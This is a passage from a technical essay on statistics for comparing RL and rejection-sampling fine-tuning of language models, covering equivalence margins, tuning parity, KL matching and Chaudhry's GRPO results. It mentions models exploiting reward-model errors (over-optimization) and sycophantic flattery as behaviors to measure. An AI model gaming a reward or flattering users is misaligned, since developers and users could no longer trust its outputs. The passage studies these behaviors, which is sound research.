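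| Standard deviation | Margin | Runs per arm, no true difference | Runs per arm, true difference of half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 18 | 50 |
| 3 points | 2 points | 39 | 112 |
| 1.5 points | 2 points | 10 | 28 |
| 1.5 points | 3 points | 5 | 13 |

In simulations, Knopov and Shvai found that a version of this formula with t-distribution thresholds is accurate when each arm has at least about five runs. They advise using five runs per arm whenever the formula gives fewer. The t-distribution thresholds add at most one or two runs to the figures in the table.

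They developed the method after an experiment of Knopov's failed to support a claim of equivalence. The experiment compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and scored how well the model told familiar images from unfamiliar ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages differed by only 0.0056, inside the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval extended beyond that margin, from −0.032 to +0.043. In a simulation based on the observed spread, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, whatever the true difference. An 80% chance of establishing it would have required 12 runs per method.

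The formula is unreliable when a few runs fail badly. Suppose nine RL runs in ten behave just like RFT runs, and the tenth has a failure rate 60 points higher. RL is then 6 points worse on average. But 59% of the time, a sample of five RL runs will include no bad run. If the runs in such a sample agree closely, the methods will pass the test for equivalence within 5 points, which makes the false-positive rate more than ten times the intended 5%. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend looking for failed runs before testing the averages, and estimating their frequency separately.

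### Choosing a margin for sycophancy

Claiming that two methods are equivalent means little without a reason for the margin, because any two methods are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their experiment, a gain below 0.01 would not have justified adopting the newer training method, which was more complicated.

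The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. A developer might accept somewhat worse answers from RFT only if it lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by at least 3 percentage points, which would make the margin 3 points.

A claim about where sycophancy comes from needs a different justification for its margin. Suppose earlier runs showed that RL raises the sycophancy rate from 5% to 12%, and someone argues that RFT on the same reward would raise it nearly as much. If "nearly" means at least three-quarters of the 7-point rise, the margin is 1.75 points. Testing the claim then takes about 50 runs per arm if the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, or six or seven if it is 1 point.

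For rare failures, a margin in percentage points can be misleading. A 2-point margin would treat rates of 0.5% and 2.4% as equivalent, although one is nearly five times the other. A limit on the ratio is more sensible, for example that neither method fails more than 1.5 times as often as the other. The laboratory can test this on the logarithms of the rates, but it needs enough answers from each model to see some failures, since zero has no logarithm.

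Researchers sometimes derive the margin from the precision of their measurements. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe, small models that read another model's internal activations, across ten language models. It sets the margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance measured in the same work. That margin allows for ordinary measurement imprecision, but a difference of 0.03 could still be important.

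When nobody can say which effects matter, Lakens also allows researchers to set the margin at the smallest effect that their available sample can reliably test. This is a poor choice for a safety claim because training fewer models widens the margin. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin would be about 6 points, so a laboratory could call failure rates of 8% and 14% equivalent.

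Researchers have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, whatever its basis. Pre-registration, which Chaudhry used, is one way to document that they did. In psychology, Riesthuis and Cribbie found that researchers often gave no adequate reason for the smallest effect they cared about, and sometimes chose it after collecting the data.

Some claims need only one side of the test. The Compendium post says that RL-trained models shouldn't be *more* directed than those from rejection sampling, which would still hold if they were less directed. The laboratory therefore only has to show that RL's score is not higher by more than the margin, which is a non-inferiority test. With a standard deviation equal to the margin, this test takes 13 runs per arm instead of 18.

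An average over several behaviors can hide differences that cancel out. In Knopov's experiment, the newer method led by 0.028 on one image set and trailed by 0.012 on another. The gap on each set exceeded the margin of 0.01, but the overall gap was only 0.0056. Likewise, RL and RFT could get equal overall scores for "directedness" if one produced more flattery and the other more repetition.

### Pilots and planned looks

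Small pilots are no more reliable for planning an equivalence test than for planning a test of differences. If the estimate from a pilot is 18 runs per arm, the 95% range for the number actually needed is 8 to 63 with five pilot runs per arm, and 7 to 142 with three. Both ranges assume that scores are normally distributed and equally spread in the two arms.

Knopov and Shvai tried the whole procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They drew five pilot runs per arm, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power, then drew that many new runs. Both arms came from the same collection, so the true difference was zero, but the test established equivalence only 60% of the time at one margin and 66% at a wider one. Two-thirds of the pilots had led to too few runs. Part of the reason was that pilots often missed a small group of poorly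 trained networks. Ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%.

Planning with a deliberately high $\sigma$ (the upper 80% confidence limit from the pilot) raised the success rates to 78% and 80%, but took about 1.5 times as many runs in total. Knopov and Shvai also advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because the pilot's results determine the size of the experiment.

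If all models answer the same test prompts, the laboratory should use the observed spread between their scores without adding a separate term for the finite test set. That term can overstate the noise, because scores from models that do well on the same prompts vary less than independent samples would. On one language test with 872 examples, adding it would have raised the number of runs needed per arm from five to 20.

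Because runs are expensive, a laboratory may also be tempted to start with a few and add seeds until the result is clear, but repeated testing makes false positives more likely. Suppose it trains four models per arm, tests for a difference at the 5% level, and adds four more per arm whenever the result isn't significant. If the methods don't differ, it has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference by the fifth test, and with an unlimited budget it would be certain to report one eventually. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that this sort of flexibility in collecting and analyzing data greatly raises false-positive rates. Someone who hopes to find no difference can instead stop at the first non-significant result.

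A sequential design allows early stopping without raising the false-positive rate. It fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one. With five equally spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. For an equivalence test with two looks, a simple and slightly conservative rule is to require a 95% confidence interval, rather than a 90% one, to fall inside the equivalence margin at each look.

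If the standard deviation and the margin are both 5 points, a laboratory could check its results after 11 runs per arm and again after 22. If the methods are the same, the experiment will stop at the first check roughly a quarter of the time, so on average it needs about as many runs as the fixed design with 18 per arm. It saves more runs when the methods clearly differ. A laboratory that sees a 12-point gap after 11 runs per arm can stop trying to show equivalence, and stopping for this reason never increases the risk of falsely claiming it.

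### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian analysis gives a direct answer to the question of how probable it is that the difference lies inside the margin. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which differences seemed plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the data. If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the updated distribution has

$$\text{mean} = D\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2\,SE^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

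With few runs, $SE$ is large and the estimate stays close to the prior. Suppose RL's observed failure rate is 1 point higher than RFT's, scores are known to vary by 3 points between runs, and the margin is 3 points. The probability that the true difference is inside the margin is then:

| Prior standard deviation | Before any runs | After 3 runs per arm | After 18 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
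| 2 points | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 points | 24% | 76% | 98% |

Most of the 94% confidence after three runs per arm came from the prior, so the figure alone overstates how much evidence those runs provided. After 18 runs per arm, the two priors lead to almost the same answer. A laboratory that reports a Bayesian estimate from a few runs should therefore show it under several priors, including one that a critic of its conclusion would accept.

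When the run-to-run standard deviation isn't known, it needs a prior too. The laboratory can base that prior on measurements of the same behavior from similar training recipes, which may be the approach's main practical advantage.

Unlike the two one-sided tests, the Bayesian probability doesn't limit how often the laboratory will wrongly claim equivalence. Lakens regards the two approaches as complementary and suggests reporting both.

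## Giving both methods equal tuning and equal optimization

Before a laboratory can compare RL with RFT, it has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and other settings for each. If it chooses well for one method and badly for the other, the arms will differ even when the methods are equally good. Let $\mu$ be a method's average score at its best settings, and $b$ the amount by which the settings actually used fall short of that. The measured difference is then

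$$D = (\mu_{\text{RL}} - \mu_{\text{RFT}}) - (b_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RFT}}) + \text{noise}$$

Extra runs reduce the noise in a comparison but don't remove the bias from unequal tuning. Suppose both methods average 60% accuracy at their best settings, but the lab copied a learning rate for RL that lowers its accuracy by 3 points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and three runs per arm, a typical 95% confidence interval for RL's deficit runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so a careful reader would draw no conclusion. With 20 runs per arm, it runs from 2.0 to 4.0 points. That interval is correct for these two configurations, but anyone who reads it as the effect of RL will be more confident in a false conclusion than they would have been with three runs.

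The remedy is tuning parity, which means giving both methods a comparable search over settings and choosing the best settings for each by the same rule. It is less obvious what makes two searches comparable.

### How the size of the search changes the winner

A larger search finds better settings, so a method's score depends partly on how hard someone looked. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting this dependence as a curve. For each search size $n$, the curve gives the expected best score among $n$ randomly chosen configurations, measured on validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing settings. A laboratory that has already tried $B$ random configurations can calculate the curve without further training. If the scores in ascending order are $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(B)}$, the estimate is

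$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the $i$-th score is the highest of $n$ random draws from the list. If five configurations score 40, 48, 52, 55 and 60, the expected best score is 51.0 (the average) for a search of one configuration and 54.8 for a search of two.

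Dodge and colleagues applied this to two ways of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with 50 random configurations each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better in searches of up to about ten configurations, and a neural network did better in larger ones. They also measured the search in training time, to recheck an earlier finding that keeping a pretrained language model frozen works better than fine-tuning it. The finding held for budgets between about six hours and a day, but fine-tuning did better with ten days.

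Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) show in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to come out too low. The formula allows the same configuration to be drawn twice, which a real search would avoid. In the example, averaging the best score over all ten pairs of different configurations gives 55.7 instead of 54.8. The bias may not matter much for choosing between methods, though. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators, found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, and suggested that low variance matters as well as low bias.

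More importantly, the formula assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply when a researcher picks each new setting after looking at the last result, as people often do when tuning RL.

### Three rules for dividing the search

RL and RFT are likely to have curves of different shapes. PPO has more settings than RFT and can fail outright when they are wrong, so its scores should vary more from one configuration to the next. Suppose RL configurations average 50 points with a standard deviation of 6, and RFT configurations average 55 with a standard deviation of 2. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best scores are:

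| Configurations tried | RL | RFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 57.3 |
| 10 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| 20 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

Now suppose that an RL run costs four times as much as an RFT run. Depending on the rule for dividing the search, the laboratory can expect any of these results:

| Rule | RL configurations | RFT configurations | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
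| Equal numbers, small search | 3 | 3 | RFT leads by 1.6 |
| Equal numbers, large search | 20 | 20 | RL leads by 2.5 |
| Equal compute | 5 | 20 | RFT leads by 1.8 |
| Tuning only the baseline | 1 | 20 | RFT leads by 8.7 |

Testing the same number of configurations for each method favors the one with fewer settings to tune. Trying three values for each of four PPO settings gives 81 combinations, of which 20 runs cover about a quarter, while trying three learning rates for RFT takes three runs. A large search favors RL instead, because RL has more to gain from tuning and also receives four times as much compute.

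Giving both methods equal compute favors the one that needs less compute per run, normally RFT. Single-round RFT saves more compute because the laboratory can sample completions once and reuse them for every fine-tuning configuration. This leaves enough compute for a thorough search, such as the 27-run sweep that Chaudhry gave RFT. Equal compute suits a developer who wants the best model from a fixed compute budget. It is less suitable for studying how RL changes behavior, because the RL arm may consist of models that nobody would deploy.

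Tuning only the baseline, here RFT, biases the result against RL. Researchers sometimes do this deliberately, because a new method that uses default settings and still beats a well-tuned baseline would probably win by more if it were tuned too. If the new method loses, the experiment shows very little. This practice is conservative only for claims in RL's favor. When the claim is that RL causes a failure, leaving RL untuned makes the claim easier to support, so a cautious laboratory would put its effort into tuning RL.

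Counting runs also leaves out tuning done by others. Published default settings may come from hundreds of earlier runs, which gives a method with good defaults a head start. No single rule for equal tuning removes all of these biases, so the most informative report plots the expected-best curve for both methods against the number of configurations and again against compute. A conclusion that holds across the full range of both plots doesn't depend on which measure is used to match the tuning.

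### Keeping the best seed

A search over settings picks the highest of several noisy scores, and so does a laboratory that trains the same configuration three times and keeps the best model. If the runs are equally good on average and their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum of three is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)] = \mu + \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma \approx \mu + 0.85\,\sigma$$

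If the standard deviation across runs is 3 points, the best of three runs scores on average 2.5 points above the method's true mean. An equally good method with only one run will lose to that best run three times out of four.

Keeping the best of three runs in both arms cancels the bias only if the arms vary equally. If RL scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and RFT scores have one of 1 point, the selection still favors RL by 1.7 points. Testing the chosen model on new prompts corrects for luck in the evaluation but not for luck in training, because the chosen model really is better than a typical one. The new score is fine for a developer who wants to release that model, but estimating what the method usually produces requires the average of all three runs.

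A hyperparameter search tends to overstate the winning configuration's performance because it selects partly for lucky runs. If a laboratory tries 20 equally good configurations, with one seed each and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will typically appear about 2.8 points better than average. The solution is to discard the winning score, retrain that configuration with new seeds, and report all of the new runs.

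Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) are unusually frank about their tuning in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They studied the "alignment tax", the loss of abilities such as translation and reading comprehension during RLHF. In their main experiments, they used iterated RFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 prompts per round and the best of 32 completions for each prompt. They took most settings from earlier work and tried three learning rates. The highest worked best, so an even higher one might have been better.

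Lin and colleagues put much more work into PPO than into RFT. They first fine-tuned the model for one pass on the answers labelers preferred, a step they don't describe for RFT. They then used more than 20 runs to search over learning rate, KL coefficient, batch size and the number of times PPO reuses each batch. Training was unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048, so they settled on 512. The final reward rose as they lowered the KL coefficient to 0.05, but at lower values the model collapsed before reaching its best reward.

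When a run collapsed, they went back to the model from three iterations earlier, started a new value model, and held the policy fixed for one iteration while the new value model trained. Training usually collapsed again after another 10 to 20 iterations, but by then the policy had reached a much higher reward. With the final settings, they trained with three seeds and kept the best run.

This was reasonable for their purpose. They wanted a strong PPO model to test whether averaging its weights with the original model's would restore lost abilities, and weren't trying to compare PPO with RFT. Using the two sets of results for that comparison would be biased toward PPO on reward, because the PPO model had a larger search, an extra round of fine-tuning, repeated rescues and the luckiest of three seeds.

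### When tuning fails

A larger hyperparameter search doesn't guarantee a well-trained model. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses a separate value model to adjust each token's probability during generation. The paper compared this method with PPO, best-of-128 and other baselines, and tried at least as many hyperparameter combinations for each baseline as for its own method. By the usual standard of counting configurations, that is generous to the baselines.

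Han and colleagues found PPO training unstable on a chat task, even after trying three well-known PPO programs and more than 20 combinations of settings on a 7-billion-parameter model. They reported the best result they could get. Their figure shows each method's average win rate over three random seeds, with error bars. For PPO, those error bars describe a configuration that the researchers themselves considered unsuccessful, and running more seeds would have measured that failure more precisely.

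The result is evidence that PPO is hard to tune on this task, which matters when choosing a method, but it is much weaker evidence about how a well-trained PPO model behaves. Lin and colleagues used the same collection of conversations with a smaller model and got PPO to reach a high reward, after a similar number of runs and with restarts. The difference could come from the model, the reward model or the restarts.

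Each method should have to meet a minimum standard, such as a given rise in reward on held-out prompts, before a laboratory compares their behavior. If no configuration of a method meets the standard, the laboratory should conclude that its tuning search failed. Once the search has chosen a configuration, runs that miss the standard should stay in the results, like any other collapsed run.

### Tuning on reward when the claim is about behavior

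Tuning on the reported measure is normal for accuracy but would be a mistake for a claim about flattery or repetition. Suppose 20 RFT configurations have about the same reward, and their flattery rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing the configuration that flatters least lowers the RFT arm's rate by more than 5 points on average. If the laboratory then chooses the RL configuration by reward, RL will appear to increase flattery only because the two configurations were chosen differently. If it chooses both by flattery, it measures how little each method can be made to flatter, not how much flattery results when developers tune for quality.

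When comparing behavior, the laboratory should tune both methods on reward or answer quality, and look at the behavior only after it has fixed the settings. The same applies to choosing checkpoints and deciding when to stop training.

Tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied why RLHF makes answers longer. On questions from the WebGPT dataset, the starting model's answers averaged 100 tokens. After PPO, they averaged 230 tokens with a KL coefficient of 0.04 but only 120 with a coefficient of 0.12. Someone who tried only one of these settings could conclude either that RL more than doubles answer length or that it has little effect on it, depending on the coefficient.

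The two models also differed in average reward, which rose from −0.45 to 0.25 with the smaller coefficient and to −0.06 with the larger one, so the model with shorter answers had learned less of what the reward model scores highly. The coefficient mattered on only one of the three datasets. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, answers grew from 203 tokens to 257 with the smaller coefficient and 250 with the larger. Singhal and colleagues chose their standard settings by reward and simulated human preferences, which is the right approach for a study of length.

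Bad tuning can exaggerate a failure in the RL arm or even cause one. According to Lin and colleagues, one sign of a collapsing PPO run is that the model suddenly refuses to answer or stops mid-sentence. In a test for excessive refusals, such a model's refusals might come from a KL coefficient of 0.03 but would look like proof that RL makes models overcautious.

Whether PPO exploits the reward model's errors also depends on tuning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. PPO with a single reward model then over-optimized unless the KL coefficient was as high as 0.2, which also reduced final quality significantly. A laboratory that tested only 0.2 would therefore have missed the over-optimization that occurs at 0.01.

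Poor tuning can also hide a failure, if it leaves the RL model close to the starting checkpoint.

### What the two arms can share

Equal tuning still leaves open how much training each arm should get. The laboratory can try to match several quantities:

| Quantity to match | What matching it controls | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and prompts | Inherited habits, topics and difficulty | How much each prompt contributes to training |
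| Reward model | Which errors are there to exploit | How far each method exploits them |
| Completions sampled | Sampling cost and chances to find rare answers | Number of updates, and which model wrote the completions |
| Gradient steps | Number of weight updates | Size of the updates and amount of new data |
| Reward reached | Progress on the shared objective | True quality, and the route to the reward |
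| KL divergence | Average distance from the starting model | Which habits changed |

Both methods should always use the same prompts and reward model, because neither method requires different ones. Matching both completions and gradient steps is harder. Chaudhry's GRPO runs used 300 steps and 19,200 completions. If RFT samples as many completions and keeps the best of every 16, it has 1,200 training examples. At 64 examples per step, one pass over them takes about 19 steps. Reaching 300 steps would take about 16 passes, and the model might start to memorize the examples. The laboratory therefore has to choose which of the two to match, and for a claim about cost it should usually match completions.

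Reward and KL divergence are results of training, so matching them changes the question. Comparing final models shows what a developer gets from each method, while comparing models at equal reward shows whether the methods have different side effects for the same progress. Suppose that RL models flatter users in 15% of answers and RFT models in 9%, but that RL also reached twice the reward. If the RL models also flattered in 9% of answers at the checkpoint where their reward matched that of the finished RFT models, the extra flattery may come from optimizing this reward further, and RFT might also reach 15% if it got that far. The Compendium's claim is about the method, so the comparison at equal reward is the fairer test.

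Two methods can reach equal reward and still differ in quality, because either may have raised its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. In Han and colleagues' experiments, PPO achieved a higher reward for concise summaries than their own method, but GPT-4 preferred their method's summaries 56% of the time. When quality could affect the behavior, the laboratory needs a second measure of quality that neither method used in training.

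### How far best-of-n can move a model

KL divergence seems a natural common scale, since a laboratory can compute it for any method. For best-of-n it even follows from $n$ alone. Rank all the completions that the starting model might write to a prompt by their reward, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given completion. For a single random completion, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ completions must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

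$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Coste and colleagues use this formula for their best-of-n results. It grows very slowly:

| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that no two completions are the same or have equal rewards. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", each half the time, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, although the formula gives 3.17 at $n=64$. For long answers, where repeats are rare, the formula should be close to the true divergence.

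Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 completions for each of 1,000 prompts. At that rate, reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Matching the failed PPO run that ended near 50 nats would take around $10^{22}$ completions per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore a usable baseline only for lightly trained RL models.

Iterated RFT is the better match for a heavily optimized RL model because it can move much further from the starting model. If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of selected completions perfectly, a second round of best-of-16 would choose among completions that were each already the best of 16, making it equivalent to best-of-256. Three rounds would be equivalent to best-of-4,096, or 7.3 nats. Four would be equivalent to best-of-65,536, or 10.1 nats, with only 64 completions per prompt in total. Real fine-tuning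 reproduces the distribution only roughly, so the laboratory has to measure the trained model's divergence instead of calculating it from $n$.

### Why equal KL is not equal optimization

Even when both methods reach the same KL divergence, they may not have optimized equally hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, compares RL with best-of-n in a synthetic setup, where a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgment and labels the data for smaller proxy reward models. Both methods optimize these proxies. RL needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to over-optimize the proxy, but the relationship between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for the two methods.

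A comparison at equal KL would therefore tend to measure RL at an earlier stage of optimization. If a failure appears only under strong optimization, best-of-n could show it at 3 nats while RL did not, and a reader might conclude that RL is safer, even though RL could show the same failure with more training. Matching the two methods on reward looks better than matching them on KL, at least in that setup, because similar proxy scores went with similar gold scores.

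The difference probably arises because best-of-n changes an answer's probability only according to its rank by reward. RL also changes behavior that the reward ignores, because its updates are noisy and many answers share the same weights. This drift increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward. The KL penalty limits the drift, but the paper reports that it raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score.

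The measured KL divergence also depends on the estimator. The usual one averages the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the starting model's. Coste and colleagues average half the square of that log ratio for PPO, because the usual estimate is noisy and can be negative. For a 40-token answer in which every token has a log ratio of 0.5, the usual method gives 20 nats. Their method gives 5 if the squares are taken token by token and 200 if the log ratio of the whole answer is squared. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 on this scale, and they caution that it differs from the scale for best-of-n. A laboratory that matches the two methods by KL has to use the same estimator for both.

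### Comparing whole curves

Comparing the methods at many levels of optimization avoids having to choose a single level. For best-of-n, the laboratory varies $n$. For RFT, it saves the model after each round, and for RL, it saves checkpoints during training or trains with several KL coefficients. It then plots reward against KL divergence for each method to see whether one method gets more reward at the same KL divergence across the whole range or only part of it.

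*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work in which best-of-n often achieved higher win rates than KL-penalized RL at the same KL divergence. Han and colleagues also compared their method with PPO at matched KL divergence, on three qualities of a summary. Their method was ahead at every divergence on two of them. On the third, conciseness, PPO had the higher reward but the lower win rate, which a plot of reward alone would not have shown.

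To test a claim about behavior, the laboratory can plot each method's failure rate against reward. If the RL and RFT curves coincide, the failure depends on how much reward the model has gained, not on which method it was trained with. If the RL curve is higher at the same reward, RL increases the failure rate beyond what the reward gain explains. The comparison works only over the range of rewards where both methods have data. If RL reaches a reward of 2.0 and RFT stops at 1.2, any comparison above 1.2 relies on a guess about where the RFT curve would go.

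The sample size is the number of runs, because checkpoints from the same run share its random variation. Each run therefore contributes one curve of behavior against reward, and the laboratory compares the curves' heights at reward levels it chose in advance. It should also measure reward and behavior on separate prompts, because a lucky set of answers could otherwise affect both measurements.

### When the claim is about RL in general

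Suppose both arms have had a good search and the laboratory has trained each winning configuration ten times. The result applies to those two configurations. Someone who claims that RL makes models more directed means something wider, which should hold for other sensible learning rates, KL coefficients and programs too. Settings then become another source of variation to sample from, which statisticians call a random factor. With $k$ configurations and $r$ runs of each, the variance of an arm's average is

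$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{config}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{kr}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{config}}$ is the standard deviation between the true averages of different configurations, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ here includes evaluation noise. Extra seeds reduce only the second term. If configurations differ by 3 points and runs of the same configuration by 1.5, twelve runs per arm give these standard errors:

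| Configurations | Runs of each | Standard error of the arm's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 3 | 1.6 points |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 points |

To support a general claim, a laboratory with twelve runs should ideally train twelve different configurations with one seed each. If it instead trains four configurations three times each, it should average the three runs of each configuration and analyze the four averages per arm. Treating all twelve runs as independent would repeat the error of pooling test answers across runs.

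The average also depends on which configurations are eligible. If the range includes learning rates that ruin the model, the average mostly measures how often training fails. The laboratory can fix a plausible range in advance, draw settings from it at random, and keep every configuration that reaches a set fraction of the best reward found for that method. It must apply the same standard to both methods before looking at the models' behavior. A broad claim about RL would also require testing more than one algorithm and implementation, because code details alone substantially changed PPO's results on simulated robots.

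A random sample of runs of this kind also provides the expected-best curve. The curve shows what each method achieves after tuning, and the runs that meet the reward standard show how behavior varies across settings a developer might reasonably have used.

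## Accuracy comparisons between RL and rejection sampling

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models released in 2023, with both methods. It built five successive versions as new preference data came in. Up to the fourth, it used only RFT, with answers sampled from the latest model. After that, it added a PPO stage starting from the RFT checkpoint.

This sequence can't isolate the effect of RL, because the model after PPO has had more training than the model before it, and more RFT might have changed it in the same way. Testing that would have required a second branch from the same checkpoint, with another round of RFT using the same prompts, reward model and number of completions. A habit that RFT created could also survive PPO, and someone who tested only the final model might attribute it to RL.

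Comparing later versions of Llama 2-Chat with earlier ones doesn't help, because Meta trained better reward models, collected more prompts and changed the RFT procedure between versions. Meta trained the third version only on the second version's answers, and it got worse at writing rhymes, so later rounds also used the best answers from older versions. The smaller models are even less suitable, since Meta sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the others on its answers.

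### GRPO against RFT on counting problems

Chaudhry applied RL and rejection sampling separately to the same starting model. One of the problems is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones and then those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and find the median. The easy training set has 100 problems that the starting model solved at least six times out of eight. The mixed set has about a third each of easy, medium and hard problems. The curated set is the 73 mixed problems that the starting model solved at least once but not every time.

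GRPO learns only from prompts with mixed results. If this filtering were the source of its advantage, RFT should do nearly as well as GRPO when trained on a set curated to contain only such prompts. The day before training began, Chaudhry registered the prediction that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower on 300 test problems with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set.

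GRPO scored higher than RFT on every prompt set. The table gives the accuracy of each seed in percent, with Welch's test, which allows for unequal spreads, applied to the three scores per arm:

| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | Gap in points | Welch's t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 67.3, 65.7, 67.7 | 79.3, 76.0, 78.0 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 0.001 |
| Easy | 66.3, 64.7, 66.7 | 77.7, 70.0, 75.3 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0.057 |
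| Mixed | 70.7, 68.7, 69.3 | 78.7, 79.3, 78.3 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 0.001 |

Only the curated comparison was in the registered plan. The plan called for equal sampling, but GRPO sampled 19,200 completions and RFT sampled 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results. Both methods sampled 19,200 completions in those, and the gaps were similar to the curated one, so the extra completions probably don't explain GRPO's lead on the curated prompts.

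The standard deviation between seeds was about 1 point in all three RFT arms. In the GRPO arms it was 0.5 points on mixed prompts, 1.7 on curated ones and 3.9 on easy ones. Because of the large variation on easy prompts, the 8.4-point gap there narrowly misses significance, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to +17 points. The interval for the gap on curated prompts is 7.5 to 14.3 points.

Chaudhry's own interval for the gap on easy problems, 4.8 to 12.1 points, excludes zero. But the widths of the paper's intervals show that they were computed by resampling test problems, not runs, so they apply only to the specific models trained.

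The result on the easy prompt set looks stronger alongside the other two, because all three GRPO runs beat all three RFT runs on every set. If the method made no difference, there would be 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 equally likely ways to assign the method labels within the sets, and only two would be this one-sided, which gives a p-value of 0.00025. This calculation treats the RFT runs as independent, but they aren't entirely, because they were trained on one shared set of samples.

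### The paper's rule for counting a difference

Chaudhry did not use a significance test. A difference counted as an effect if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation of the seeds and had the same sign on a second, harder set of problems. With $n$ runs per arm, the first condition is equivalent to a t-test with the threshold

$$|t| > \frac{2}{\sqrt{2/n}} = \sqrt{2n}$$

With three runs per arm, the threshold is 2.45, and a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom exceeds that 7% of the time when there is no difference. The rate would be 18% with two runs per arm and about 1% with five. The 7% rate assumes that the two arms have similar spreads, and it rises to as much as 13% if nearly all the variation is in one arm, as in the easy comparison.

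Requiring the same sign on the harder problems would halve these rates if the two test results were independent. Both results come from the same models, so the true reduction is probably smaller. The rule is therefore roughly as strict as a conventional 5% test when the spreads are equal. Its strictness matters mainly for the smaller differences in the paper, since GRPO's lead on the curated prompts is almost four times the rule's threshold.

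### Noise that the seeds leave out

The RFT runs all share one draw of completions, which adds an error that is missing from the variation between seeds and isn't reduced by averaging over them. Even if this error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the curated gap would still be 4.7 standard errors from zero.

The hardware also adds variation. When Chaudhry retested a model on the same machine, every completion was identical. On a different machine, 6–10% of problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although the model always picked its most probable token. Most of these changes canceled out, but accuracy still moved by up to 2.3 points. That is too small to explain GRPO's lead over RFT, but it is nearly as large as the 2.7 points RFT lost with curated prompts and more than half of the 3.7 points it gained from mixed prompts instead of easy ones.

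Truncation works against GRPO because its models wrote longer answers. Chaudhry cut off completions at 4,352 tokens and marked the truncated ones wrong. The GRPO models reached this limit on up to 10.3% of test problems, compared with at most 3.3% for RFT. Even if every truncated RFT answer had been right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the harder set, 20–55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. With twice the limit, GRPO's lead with the curated prompts grew to 15.0 points on the test problems and 11.5 on the harder ones.

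### What RFT failed to do

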